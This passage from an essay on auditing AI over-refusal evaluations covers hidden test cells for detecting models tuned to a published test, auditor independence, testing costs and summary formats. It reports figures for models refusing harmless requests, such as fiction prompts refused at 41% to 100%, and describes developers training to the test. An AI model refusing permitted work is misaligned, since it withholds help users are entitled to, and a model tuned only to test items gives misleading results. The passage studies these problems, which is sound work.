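Developers may also train their models to do well in the published cells. NFHA warns that evaluation frameworks often become targets for optimization. Training in response to a bad result on fiction, for example, is harmless if the model gets better at handling all kinds of fiction, but not if it improves only on prompts like those in the test.

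An auditor can check whether a developer has tuned a model to the test by keeping some cells hidden. Suppose the auditor publishes 80 of 100 cells and keeps 20 secret, chosen at random so that they should be about as difficult as the rest. If the model refuses 2% of harmless requests in the published cells and 9% in the hidden ones, the developer has probably tuned it to the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a program on a similar principle, which tests models on data they can't have seen, beginning with models that read images as well as text.

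Readers can't check the prompts in hidden cells, so the auditor could publish those cells each year and replace them with new ones. Keeping some cells unchanged would still allow comparisons from one year to the next.

All of this depends on the auditor. Unlike most outside testers, an auditor with full access could switch off the filters, measure traffic weights from real use and check that the developer didn't change the categories after seeing the results. But an auditor that the developer pays and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient. The contract should at least let the auditor publish its conclusions without the developer's approval.

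### Is it worth the cost?

A thorough breakdown is expensive. Finding the combinations of topic and language where a model refuses 10% of harmless prompts takes about 15,000 prompts for 16 topics and seven languages, and adding matched harmful prompts would double that. People have to write or check the prompts and label some of the responses, which costs more than running them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

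Testing in two stages can cut the cost by more than three-quarters. The first stage sends 23 harmless prompts to each of the 112 cells, or 2,576 in total, and usually reveals any cell with a refusal rate of 30% or more. If it flags five cells, the second stage sends 200 new prompts to each, adding another 1,000. This approach would miss many of the cells with a 10% refusal rate, but a developer could accept that and limit the claim accordingly.

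Large companies have a weaker case for limiting the test. A company with a billion users has the resources to run 30,000 prompts, and it already has the traffic data that outsiders lack. For a university group, the minimum version is a reasonable standard.

The remaining objection is that hundreds of rates can make the few that matter hard to find. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that long, detailed documents can overwhelm readers, and suggest different versions for different audiences or a format that reveals more detail on request. NIST has tried something similar in ARIA, a program for testing AI systems in realistic conditions. According to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, ARIA arranges results in a tree so that evaluators can start with the summary and then look at the details.

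Setting limits before the test makes the summary much shorter. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends such limits for deciding whether a system is ready for use. If the ceiling for over-refusal were 10% in every cell, for example, the first page could give the traffic-weighted average and list only the cells above 10%. A company choosing a model for a writing service would then see two lines about the fiction defense, one giving over-refusal on the company's traffic as 41% and the other listing fiction, the only cell above the ceiling, at 100%.
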